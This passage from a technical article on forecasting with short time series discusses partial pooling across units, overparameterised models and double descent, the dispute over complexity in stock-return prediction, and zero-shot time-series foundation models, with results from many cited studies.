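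The weight does not have to be exact. With four observations per unit, a weight of 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5 gives an error of 0.625, well below 1. With 16 observations, any weight between 0.6 and 1 gives a lower error than the unit's own average.

Bai and Chu tested how much partial pooling helps at different lengths of history when forecasting intermittent demand, meaning sales of products that often sell nothing for months. They used two monthly datasets with thousands of series each. With only six months of history, switching off the shared part of their model raised forecast loss by 5 percent on one dataset and 12 percent on the other. With the full histories, the increase was about 1 percent.

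They also point out that pooling still matters for long records if the forecaster gives old data less weight. If each observation counts 10 percent less than the one after it, even an endless record is worth at most ten recent observations. With a κ of 4, the weight on a unit's own average could not exceed 10/14, or 71 percent.

*Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026) reports a larger effect from pooling on a harder problem, estimating how a series responds to a shock over the following periods. With 25 to 60 observations per series, pooling cut the average absolute error by about 80 percent at short and medium horizons and 90 percent at long ones. With 500 observations, pooling typically made the estimates slightly worse, probably because it added bias.

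### From averages to regressions

The same trade-off applies to regression coefficients. A longer history reduces the error from fitting each unit separately. Pick and Timmermann's formula for the error of a pooled fit includes a squared bias that depends on how much the coefficients vary between units. Adding more years or more units does not remove this bias.

Pick and Timmermann illustrate this with a simulation of a one-predictor model. When all units had the same coefficient, the pooled forecast had a much lower error than the separate one. As the coefficients spread out, the pooled error rose past the separate error, which stayed constant. A mixture of the two with estimated weights was slightly worse than pooling when the units were nearly identical, because the weights were imprecise, but better than both once the units differed enough.

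To estimate these weights, the forecaster subtracts the average estimation variance from the variance of the separately fitted coefficients, as for averages, because the coefficients differ partly by chance. The result can be negative in small samples, so researchers restrict the weights to between 0 and 1.

A forecaster can also pool only some of the parameters. In a fixed-effects model, each unit has its own intercept and all units share the slopes. A random-effects model also shares the slopes but pulls the intercepts towards a common value, using the weight *n*/(*n* + κ) from the previous example. These models suit units that have different levels but respond to the predictors in the same way.

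Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared methods that fit each unit separately, pool all units together, or take other approaches, using house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and 187 categories of consumer prices. For house prices, pooled forecasts had an average squared error 8 percent lower than separate forecasts, which were the worst of all the methods in more than half the areas. The ranking reversed when the predictors were close to their average values, where a separate regression has the least estimation error.

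For consumer prices, separate forecasts were the worst for 44 percent of the categories and pooled forecasts were the worst for 40 percent. An empirical Bayes method, a form of partial pooling that estimates the spread between units from the data, beat the separate forecasts for 98 percent of the categories. It was the best method for 39 percent and never the worst. Partial pooling was useful here partly because it did not require knowing in advance which categories were unusual.

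### A test with speedrunning records

Speedrunners compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible, and the website speedrun.com lists their records. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used these lists to test partial pooling on short data series. From the 100 most popular games, they took every category (a game with a particular set of rules) that had at least 50 world records by October 2022, which gave 25 categories and 1,731 records.

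They measured each improvement as the logarithm of the old record time divided by the new one. Improvements tend to shrink as records accumulate, so their model for the improvement after record number *t* is

log(improvement) = α + β × log(*t*) + noise

Each category has its own α and β, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions common to all 25 categories. Fitting the model therefore pulls each category's values towards the average. The first ten records of each category give nine improvements per category, or 225 in total. The average estimates were −2.03 for α and −1.30 for β. At these values, the first improvement typically shortens the record by about 12 percent, and the tenth is about a twentieth as large.

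Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first *K* records of each category and forecast the size of all later improvements. They compared it with separate fits of the same equation, with a forecast of no improvement, and with a moving average of past improvements that gave more weight to recent ones. They chose the moving average's rate of decay in hindsight, to make it as accurate as possible. The table gives the errors on a measure based on squared error:

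| Method | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 20 | *K* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.546% | 3.314% | 3.332% | 1.346% | 1.357% |
| Separate fits | 3.538% | 3.173% | 3.221% | 1.225% | 1.252% |
| Partial pooling | 3.285% | 3.163% | 3.203% | 1.224% | 1.272% |
| Moving average | 3.790% | 3.447% | 3.319% | 1.268% | 1.281% |

Partial pooling clearly beats the separate fits only at *K* = 3, where its error is about 7 percent lower. Three records contain two improvements, so a separate fit starts by estimating two parameters from two points. At *K* = 5, partial pooling's error is only 0.3 percent lower, and at *K* = 30 the separate fits are slightly better. The separate fits had an advantage because they used every record up to the one being forecast, while the partially pooled model used only the first *K*.

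The columns are not a learning curve, because the test cases change with *K*. The forecast of no improvement is the same for every *K*, but its error falls from 3.3 percent at *K* = 10 to 1.3 percent at *K* = 20. This must be because the test cases at *K* = 20 no longer include the early improvements.

Partial pooling reduces squared error only slightly. At *K* = 10, its error is 4 percent lower than that of a forecast of no improvement and 0.6 percent lower than that of separate fits. Most of the squared error comes from a few very large improvements that no model predicted. Average absolute error gives these less weight, and by that measure partial pooling's error is 23 percent lower than that of a forecast of no improvement and 4 percent lower than that of separate fits.

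Forecasting no improvement is also a weak baseline in this test, because every test case is an improvement that did happen. Erdil and Sevilla ran a fairer test by forecasting the record eight weeks ahead, whether or not it had been broken by then. Their error was 3.17 percent, against 3.99 percent for a forecast of no change. They combined separate fits with a model of the time between records, and started from the 15th record or later.

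They then applied partial pooling to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They used 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements on the best previous result. They held back the last improvement on each, which left an average of 3.8 per benchmark for fitting. Each benchmark had its own α, but all shared one β, because letting β vary did not improve the forecasts.

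The error in forecasting the final improvement was 16.93 percent, compared with 24.04 percent for a baseline that forecast no improvement. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3 percent. But the baseline was again certain to be wrong, because the held-back improvements had all happened. Erdil and Sevilla did not report separate fits for the benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pooling. The data end in November 2021, and the result is evidence about the forecasting method rather than the current pace of AI progress.

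### Why a pooled model can be more complex

Pooling fits a single function to all units, but that function can still forecast units that behave differently. Its input is the past of the series it is forecasting, so it can treat different histories differently. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) prove that for any set of forecasts from separate models, there is a single function that produces the same forecasts, provided it can use the whole of each series.

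A pooled model that uses only recent values may not be able to tell regions apart. Suppose one region usually has 10 percent unemployment and another 6 percent, and both had 8 percent last year. A pooled model that uses only last year's rate must give both the same forecast. In the invented unemployment data, the best such model would have an expected squared error of 3.3. A model that used the last five years' rates could tell the regions apart fairly well, and its error could be as low as 2.4, but it would have only five usable rows per region to learn from, or 60 in total.

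The main argument for pooling concerns overfitting. Montero-Manso and Hyndman start from a standard limit on the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error. Suppose that there are *U* independent units, each with a record worth *N* independent observations, and that the fitting method chooses from *M* possible functions. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ,

out-of-sample error < in-sample error + √[(log *M* + log(2/δ)) / (2*NU*)]

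With separate models, the forecaster chooses a function for each unit. If each unit has *H* candidates, there are *H*^*U* possible combinations, so log *M* is *U* × log *H*. The *U* cancels the *U* in the denominator, leaving log *H*/(2*N*). Adding units therefore increases the data and the number of functions to estimate in the same proportion. With a pooled model, the forecaster chooses one function for all units, so *M* stays the same and the limit gets tighter with every unit added.

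If each of 12 regions has three candidate functions, there are 3¹², or 531,441, ways to choose one function per region. A pooled model chosen from 531,441 candidates would have the same limit on its overfitting as those 12 separate choices. Similarly, 12 separate models with two coefficients each are as complex, by this measure, as one pooled model with 24 coefficients. A forecaster who pools can therefore use more past values, more predictors or a nonlinear model without a higher risk of overfitting than separate fits would have.

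This argument has two weaknesses for small panels. It assumes that the units are independent, but regions that share yearly shocks are not. It also compares upper bounds on the error, and the method with the lower bound can still have the higher error.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one linear model to all 617 monthly series of the first M competition. The series covered subjects from economics to demographics, so they were not obviously alike. The model forecast each month from the previous 25 and had only 25 parameters, but it was more accurate than standard methods fitted to each series separately. One of those methods, ARIMA, needed about 1,600 parameters for the whole set. The single model's accuracy improved by almost 30 percent when it used the previous 13 months instead of 12, which let it include the same month of the previous year.

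In several collections, the separate models had lower in-sample errors than the pooled ones but a larger gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error. This supports the view that separate fits lose accuracy because they overfit, not because they are too simple for the data.

Pooled models can also be too simple. On the monthly series of the third M competition, the pooled linear model was much less accurate than the separate methods, while a pooled neural network nearly matched them. On all 100,000 series of the fourth competition, which range from hourly to yearly data, plain pooled models did worse than separate ones. Adding information about each series, such as whether it was monthly or yearly, let the pooled neural network beat all the separate methods. Hundreds or thousands of series provide enough data to fit such additions, but 12 short series support far fewer. Models pre-trained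 on large collections of unrelated series, which a later section covers, are one way to address this.

### Choosing which countries to pool

Pooling does not have to include every available unit. Bolhuis and Rayner (2020), in *The More the Merrier?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, propose a way to choose them. They nowcast economic growth, which means estimating it for a current quarter before the official figures appear. Their data covered up to 102 countries from 1987 to 2018, and the method works as follows:

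1. Fit a random forest to each country's data.
2. Use each country's model to predict growth in the target country, and rank the countries by how well their models do.
3. Fit a pooled model to the closest countries, adding them in order of rank, and keep the number of countries that gives the lowest test error.

For Turkey, the error fell by about 15 percent as the pool grew to around 20 countries and then rose again, the U-shape expected when variance falls and bias grows. For most of the nine countries in the study, the best pool had 20 to 60 members. Lithuania's had only five to ten, and Iceland's best pool was Iceland alone. For Austria and Germany, very large pools were worse than the country's own data alone.

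Bolhuis and Rayner report gains of 10 to 20 percent over using one country or all of them, but these are probably too high. They chose each pool's size, out of about 100 options, by its error on the test data and then reported that same error, so some of the gain is due to chance. A fair test would choose the pool size on earlier years and measure the gain on later ones.

Closeness to the target may matter less for other problems. Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, forecast daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus up to seven days ahead. They trained boosted trees and a Transformer, a type of neural network, either on Cyprus alone or on all the European countries with sufficiently complete data. The models used the previous 14 days as input. The table gives the average percentage error in three test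 periods, along with that of the best of four simple methods, such as last week's average:

| Test period | Best simple method | Trees, Cyprus only | Trees, all countries | Transformer, Cyprus only | Transformer, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the largest wave and the final wave | 31.2 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 32.4 | 24.1 |
| A quiet period | 22.1 | 25.3 | 19.2 | 28.7 | 19.6 |
| The end of the study | 24.5 | 25.1 | 20.3 | 30.5 | 21.4 |

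The complex models trained on Cyprus alone did worse than the best simple method in five of six comparisons, while those trained on all countries always did better. They were therefore worth using only when the data were pooled.

The gain from training on all countries depended on how many past days the model used as input, which is consistent with Montero-Manso and Hyndman's argument. In the first test period, with seven days of input, the trees had a slightly higher percentage error when trained on all countries (28.3) than when trained on Cyprus alone (27.5). With two weeks of input, the error fell to 24.5 for the trees trained on all countries but barely changed, at 27.4, for those trained on Cyprus alone. Training on all countries also made the trees slightly worse on the days between waves in that period.

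Komodromos and colleagues also tried training only on countries whose case numbers were correlated with those of Cyprus, or only on the others. Neither group was consistently better than using all countries. For the Transformer, the weakly correlated countries gave a lower error than the correlated ones (23.5 against 26.5), though its results varied a lot between training runs. One explanation they offer is that waves can have similar shapes in countries where they come at different times. The study covers one target country and one disease, so it shows that pooling can help, but not how often it does.

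### Pooling in calm years and in a crisis

Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, studied growth in the 19 countries that then made up the euro area. They derived upper limits on the squared error of a euro-area forecast that adds up the countries' forecasts. If every country's model is equally complex, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimation error in these limits is proportional to 1/*T* with separate fits and 1/(*N*²*T*) with a pooled fit, where *T* is the length of the history and *N* is the number of countries. One factor of *N* comes from fitting the model to more data, and the other from averaging over countries.

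The pooled limit also includes a bias term if the countries have different coefficients, so pooling is more accurate only if this bias is smaller than the reduction in estimation error. The theorems assume that the countries are independent of each other, which euro-area economies are not, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

Babii and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulations. The table gives the squared error of separate fits divided by that of a pooled fit for 20 units, so a value above 1 means that pooling was better. Only one of the 50 or 500 candidate predictors affected the outcome, with an average coefficient of 0.5. The columns give the standard deviation of that coefficient across units (the intercepts varied by the same amount):

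| Periods | Candidate predictors | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 50 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 35 | 500 | 1.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 500 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

With short histories and many candidate predictors, pooling was better even when the units differed greatly. With 100 periods and 50 predictors, fitting each unit separately was better even when the coefficients differed only a little across units.

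On real data, the ranking depended on the test period. The next table gives the errors of nowcasts made at the end of each quarter, relative to a model that used only data for the euro area as a whole. Values below 1 are better than that model:

| Method | 2016–2022 | 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.66 | 2.17 |
| Separate | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Combination of several models | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Before the pandemic, the pooled model's error was more than twice that of the euro-area model and almost three times that of the separate fits. Over the whole period, the pooled model did best. But the euro-area model's error was about 19 times larger over the whole period than before the pandemic, so the 16 quarters up to 2019 contributed less than 0.2 percent of its total squared error. The first column therefore mostly reflects how the methods did in a few pandemic quarters, when all 19 economies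 collapsed and recovered together.

Averaging the forecasts from the pooled and separate models was nearly as good as the best method in both periods, which is useful when a forecaster does not know whether the next quarter will be calm.

### When pooling fails and how to tell

Pooling can increase the error for units that are far from the others, even when it helps on average. In the example with four observations per unit, the half-and-half mixture has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.25*d*² for a unit whose true level is *d* away from the overall average. The unit's own average has an expected squared error of 1, whatever the unit's true level. The mixture is therefore worse for units more than 1.73 away, which is about 8 percent of units if the levels follow a normal distribution. For a unit 3 away, the mixture's error is 2.5.

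Pesaran and colleagues found the same pattern. Pooled forecasts were more accurate than separate ones for most series but had large errors for a minority whose parameters were far from the average. An average error over all units can hide this, so a forecaster should also compare the pooled and separate errors for each unit.

With short records, the test errors for a single unit are very uncertain, and their direction is often a more useful sign that a pooled model is biased for that unit, because a biased model tends to miss on the same side year after year. In the unemployment data, the average of all regions would typically be about 3 points too low for a region whose usual rate is 11 percent. Relative to the other regions, a region's average miss over ten years has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a gap of 3 points is clearly not chance. A gap of half a point could be chance,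 but ignoring it would add only 0.25 to the squared error.

Learning curves can also reveal the bias from pooling. If the pooled model's error has levelled off as data are added, while the separate fits' error is still falling towards it, the forecaster should let more of the parameters vary between units, starting with the intercepts.

A pooled model can also fail because the units have different scales. For example, the largest countries would dominate a fit to raw COVID-19 case counts. Komodromos and colleagues avoided this by taking logarithms of the counts and, for the Transformer, rescaling each country's series to the same mean and variance. The forecaster has to calculate such means and variances from the training years only, because including the test years would give the model information about the future.

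## Very large and pre-trained models with little data

Suppose a forecaster predicts each region's unemployment rate from last year's rates in all 12 regions. This model, which economists call a vector autoregression, has *p*²*L* coefficients for *p* series and *L* past values of each (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). Here that is 144. Each region's equation has 12 coefficients, with only nine usable years of data to estimate them.

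Some models with far more parameters than observations forecast well, although the ten-predictor example suggests they should forecast badly. Pre-trained networks with hundreds of millions of parameters now forecast series of a few dozen values. The trade-off between bias and variance still applies to both. When a model has enough surplus parameters, its forecasts hardly respond to the training data, which lowers the variance and adds bias. Other data have already fixed a pre-trained network's parameters, so little is left to estimate from a short series, and the bias depends on what those other data contained.

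### More parameters than observations

Least squares with *n* coefficients can fit all *n* training cases exactly. With more coefficients, infinitely many sets of them fit exactly, and the usual rule is to take the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution.

Belkin and colleagues, whose formula gave the errors in the ten-predictor example, also derived one for this case. If the model includes every relevant predictor and *k* is greater than *n* + 1, the expected squared error is

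noise × (1 + *n*/(*k* − *n* − 1)) + signal × (1 − *n*/*k*)

The signal is the part of the outcome's variance that comes from the predictors. The table uses 12 training cases and a noise variance of 1. The signal is 0 in one column and 0.5 in the other, where it is split evenly among the predictors.

| Number of predictors | Error, useless predictors | Error, predictors worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always forecast zero) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
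| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 12 | infinite | infinite |
| 14 | 13.00 | 13.07 |
| 24 | 2.09 | 2.34 |
| 120 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| 12,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The error in the last column falls, rises until the model can just fit every training case, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. With 12 predictors and 12 cases there is only one exact fit, and its coefficients are often huge because they have to reproduce all the noise.

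An example with one training case shows why further predictors lower the error. The outcome is 6 and the *k* predictors all equal 1. Any coefficients that sum to 6 fit the case exactly, and the set with the smallest sum of squares gives each predictor a coefficient of 6/*k*. If each predictor in a new case is independently equally likely to be 1 or −1, the forecast is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 6/√*k*. That is 3 with four predictors, 0.6 with 100 and 0.06 with 10,000. With more predictors, the model still fits the training case exactly, but that case has less effect on forecasts for other cases.

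The same shrinkage removes real effects. With 12 cases and 12,000 predictors, the fitted coefficients keep on average 0.1 percent of their true size, so the second descent in the last column ends at 1.50, the error from always forecasting zero. If the signal were stronger, with the predictors adding 4 to the outcome's variance, a model with 26 of them would have an error of 4.08, compared with 5.00 for always forecasting zero. Surplus parameters can also be harmless when a few underlying patterns account for most of the variation in the predictors and in the outcome, because the shrinkage then mainly affects the remaining variation.

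Ridge regression shrinks coefficients by adding a penalty, *z* times the sum of their squares, to the in-sample error. The smallest-norm solution is the limit as *z* approaches zero, which is why economists call it "ridgeless". A well-chosen penalty removes the peak in the error curve. *Inductive biases stick around*, an online essay, uses double descent to argue that, of two models that fit their data exactly, the larger can be the simpler. One reader objected that the peak disappears if training ends as soon as the error on held-back data stops improving, which has a similar effect to a penalty.

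Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, measure complexity by effective degrees of freedom, which is the total covariance between outcomes and fitted values divided by the noise variance. In ordinary least squares, this equals the number of coefficients. A ridge model with 1,000 predictors and a penalty of a billion has about one effective degree of freedom, from the intercept, whereas an unpenalised model with 15 predictors and an intercept has 16.

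Effective degrees of freedom are also an incomplete measure once a model fits exactly. Without a penalty, the models with 24 and 12,000 predictors in the table both have 12 effective degrees of freedom, but their errors on useless predictors are 2.09 and 1.00. The measure describes how closely a model follows its training outcomes, whereas the variance of a new forecast equals the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights that the forecast puts on those outcomes. That sum averages 1.09 with 24 predictors and 0.001 with 12,000.

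### The dispute over stock returns

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that forecasts of the US stock market benefit from a "virtue of complexity". They started with 15 predictors, including inflation, the Treasury bill rate and last month's return. They took a random weighted sum of the 15, used its sine and cosine as two new predictors, and repeated this up to 6,000 times. They fitted a ridge regression to the latest 12 months, forecast the next month's return above the risk-free rate, and set the size of the investment in proportion to the forecast. Performance rose with the number of predictors, up to 12,000, or 1,000 for each month of data.

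Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise on data from 1927 to 2020, but gave the model an intercept and centred the predictors on their 12-month averages. The penalty does not shrink the intercept, so as the penalty grows, the forecast approaches the average return over the 12 months. The table compares strategies by their Sharpe ratios. The R² is the reduction in squared error relative to forecasting with the 12-month average return, and the correlation is between each strategy's returns and those of a strategy that uses that average as its forecast.

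| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1931–1974 | Sharpe ratio, 1975–2020 | R², 1931–2020 | Correlation, 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | – | – |
| 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 12,000 predictors, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.86 |
| 12,000 predictors, penalty of 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 12,000 predictors, penalty of a billion | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

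Even without a penalty, the model's strategy mostly followed the average. None of the versions forecast better than the average, and after 1975 all of them did worse than holding the market. Guo and colleagues attribute the original result to predictors that were not centred, whose non-zero averages let a model with no intercept track the average return.

The most direct evidence comes from a test by Guo and colleagues, which replaced the predictors for each 12-month window with those from a random other period and left the returns in place. The real predictors gave a Sharpe ratio at the 33rd percentile of 100 such runs, so predictors from the wrong dates usually did better.

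Another piece of Guo and colleagues' evidence is weaker. They used the data to choose a penalty each month, and took it as a sign that the predictors are useless when they ended up with the largest allowed value 48 percent of the time. But they chose each penalty by its error in a single month. Returns vary so much more than the forecasts do that, in any one month, either the smallest or the largest penalty will usually have the lowest error, more or less by chance.

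The 12-month average is also a weak baseline. If the expected return were constant, the average's expected squared error would be 8 percent above the noise variance, and an average over a longer period would have a lower error.

*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026) summarises other critiques. Buncic (2025) also found that adding a constant makes performance fall with complexity instead of rising. Nagel (2025) showed that the strategy amounts to following recent returns, with smaller positions when volatility is high. Guo and colleagues' version of Nagel's rule gives the latest month a weight of 12/78 and the earliest 1/78. Cartea and colleagues (2025) argued that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou underestimated the noise that extra predictors add.

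Coqueret and Laguerre are concerned that the relationship between predictors and returns changes. In their formula for independent predictors, such a change adds an error proportional to *n*/*k* when there are more predictors (*k*) than observations (*n*). With 1,000 predictors per month, the effect is tiny because the model has learned almost nothing that could become outdated. The strategy was still unreliable. When they replicated it, the average monthly return was about 4 percent over the full sample, but 7 percent in 2005–2019 and 0.5 percent in 1975–1989.

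#### Could short samples hide real predictability?

A model's failure to beat the average does not prove that there is nothing to predict. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, calculate how much predictability a short sample could hide. They average the sum of squared weights over the test forecasts and call the result the limits-to-learning gap, *G* here. It depends only on the predictors and the method. If nothing were predictable, a model's R² relative to always forecasting zero would be about −*G*. A model that does better than that must be picking up some signal, so a forecaster who knew the true relationship would have an R² of at least

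(measured R² + *G*)/(1 + *G*)

If *G* is 0.25 and the measured R² is 0, for example, the true R² is at least 20 percent.

Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 20 percent of the variance of market returns is predictable in principle, although their measured R² is negative and the best monthly models reach only 1 to 2 percent. For the part of the Treasury bill rate that its own previous value does not explain, the estimated lower bound was 10 percent, and their best nonlinear model reached an R² of 10 percent. So a gap between the lower bound and the measured R² can point to a signal that a better model can find.

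The figure for stock returns is harder to accept because the derivation requires constant noise variance, and stock market volatility changes over time. If the training data had half the noise variance of the test data and *G* were 0.5, a model with no predictive power would have an R² of −0.25, and the formula would give it a true R² of at least 17 percent. Kelly and Malamud are also defending their own earlier claim, and both have ties to the investment firm AQR.

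The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues show that these models do no better than an average, as would happen if the predictors were useless or if 12 months were too few to learn from them. Chen and colleagues do not offer a way to turn the hidden 20 percent into a forecast. Either way, someone with 12 months of returns has no good reason to prefer the 12,000 predictors.

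### Pre-training on other series

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained once on a vast collection of series and then applied to new series without refitting, which is called zero-shot forecasting. One example is Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes it as having 330 million parameters and more than a trillion training values, including Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and artificial series. Given the history of a series, it returns a median forecast and a range around it. Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and the smaller TiRex work similarly.

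The earlier example of partial pooling shows what this does to the error. The units' levels have a variance of 1, the observations have a noise variance of 4, and a forecaster mixes a unit's own average with a common average. Suppose the forecaster takes the common average and the weights from a huge outside collection. Neither has any variance, because neither depends on the short record. But the collection may differ from the units of interest. The table gives the expected squared error in estimating a unit's level:

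| Observations of the unit | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's own average | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Mixture, collection with the right average | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| Mixture, collection whose average is off by 2 | 3.36 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.073 |

With a single observation, even the unsuitable collection improves the estimate. With four or more, it makes the estimate worse, although this effect shrinks as the record grows. Foundation models are more flexible because they rescale each series and can take its level from the history. Their equivalent of a wrong average would be a learned pattern that doesn't fit the series, for example that growth tends to slow down.

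#### Short histories

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes. The model forecast the next 12 values of each series from a history of 24, 48, 96 or 200 values. They divided its average absolute error by the average error of a no-change forecast within the history. For seasonal series, they replaced the no-change forecast with one that repeats the value from a year earlier.

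TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and one or another of five classical methods did in the other 20. But the classical methods did worse in their worst cases. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while the error of AutoARIMA, which selects the form of an ARIMA model automatically, reached 2.22 times that of the best method in one case. The other four foundation models in the study had worst-case ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so pre-training alone does not explain TimesFM-3's robustness.

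TimesFM-3's clearest gain was on monthly series with only two years of history. On data from a seasonal exponential smoothing process, its scaled error was 1.15, compared with 3.03 for the software that fits such processes, which never chose a seasonal form. Repeating the value from the same month a year earlier would have given an error of 1.14, so knowing that the data were seasonal helped as much as pre-training. On another seasonal process, with at least four years of data, AutoARIMA's error was 21 to 24 percent lower than TimesFM-3's.

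When ARIMA was given the correct form and only had to estimate its coefficients, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases. On three non-seasonal processes with 24 values, having to choose the form raised AutoARIMA's error by 10 to 14 percent. On short series, much of the benefit of pre-training therefore seems to come from avoiding the variance of choosing a model.

They found a similar pattern in 1,000 real monthly series from the fourth M competition. They forecast the last 18 months of each series and varied how much of the earlier history they supplied:

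| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Same month of the previous year | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

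With 24 months of data, TiRex and TimesFM-3 had errors 5 to 6 percent lower than the average of three classical methods. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. With 48 months, the difference disappeared. With full histories, TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the entries that ranked fifth to seventh in the 2018 competition, and worse than the top four.

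*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found that more history usually helps these models, but not always. Chronos-2's error on Poland's hourly electricity load fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent as the history grew from 120 to 624 hours. TimesFM's error on traffic counts recorded every second fell from 36 to 21 percent as the history grew from 180 to 1,260 values, but rose to 22.5 percent at 2,460.

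They also report much larger advantages over statistical methods than Ebrahim and colleagues do. For electricity load 12 hours ahead, the best foundation models had errors of about 4 percent, against 13 percent or more for ARIMA and a running average. But they included no baseline that repeats the load from the same hour of the previous day or week, an obvious choice for such data. On a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index, where little is predictable, a random walk with drift had an error of 0.79 percent one day ahead, and TiRex had an error of 0.80 percent.

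These histories are all longer than the ten yearly values in the unemployment example. TimesFM-3 processes its input in blocks of 32 values, so ten values would fill less than a third of one block. It is an open question whether its advantage at 24 months grows or disappears with only ten values.

#### Exponential growth and leading indicators

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested the foundation models Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 artificial processes, some so simple that the right forecast is obvious. All three did badly on exponential growth. Their forecasts also leaned towards the historical average and varied too little. On trends and repeating cycles, the forecasts varied from step to step about half as much as the true values.

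They also gave the models a perfect leading indicator, a second series that contained the target's future values. For a random walk, which is otherwise unpredictable, this should have cut the error to almost nothing. Chronos-2's error, relative to a simple baseline, fell only from 1.02 to 0.98.

Some of these faults come from the training data. After extra training on exponential series, Chronos-2 improved by more than 50 percent on three measures, so its architecture can represent exponential growth. Extra training on leading indicators improved it by 17 to 24 percent, but training on all 28 processes at once produced only small gains. For a series such as a falling technology cost, a forecaster could take logarithms first. This turns exponential change into a straight line, which Chronos-2 already forecast well.

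Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, at forecasting the flow of the Delaware River. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges, so the upstream gauge is a real leading indicator for the downstream one. Adding this indicator lowered DLinear's error by 24 percent and Chronos-2's by 6 percent. Their errors ended up almost equal (6.69 and 6.74) because Chronos-2 had been more accurate without the indicator. In a more artificial test, they supplied the future price of Nvidia shares as an indicator, which lowered DLinear's error by 62 percent and Chronos-2's by 6 percent.

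DLinear was trained on a long record, and 840 parameters would be far too many for ten yearly values. A regression with one coefficient for the indicator might work if knowledge of the subject suggests which indicator to use and how long the delay is.

Foundation models can also fail at long horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated growth that levels off near 200 and gave the models the first 200 values, by which time the series was flat. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 over the next 48 steps, and the two other foundation models also forecast declines. AutoARIMA had a smaller error than any of them, and repeating the last value had a smaller error still.

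### Leakage from the pre-training data

A pre-trained model's score is hard to interpret if its training data included the test data or something closely related. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 foundation models and found that only about 6 percent had never appeared in any model's training data.

The leak can also be indirect. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on a city's bus passengers and tested on its metro passengers over the same dates. The test series is new, but the training data contain the same holidays, storms and strikes.

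Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that "zero-shot" only means that nobody adjusted the model's parameters to the target series. The label does not specify what information the model had, and some systems also search a library of other series when they forecast. Kong and colleagues want benchmarks to list the training sources and any extra inputs next to each score, and to rank systems separately when they have access to different information.

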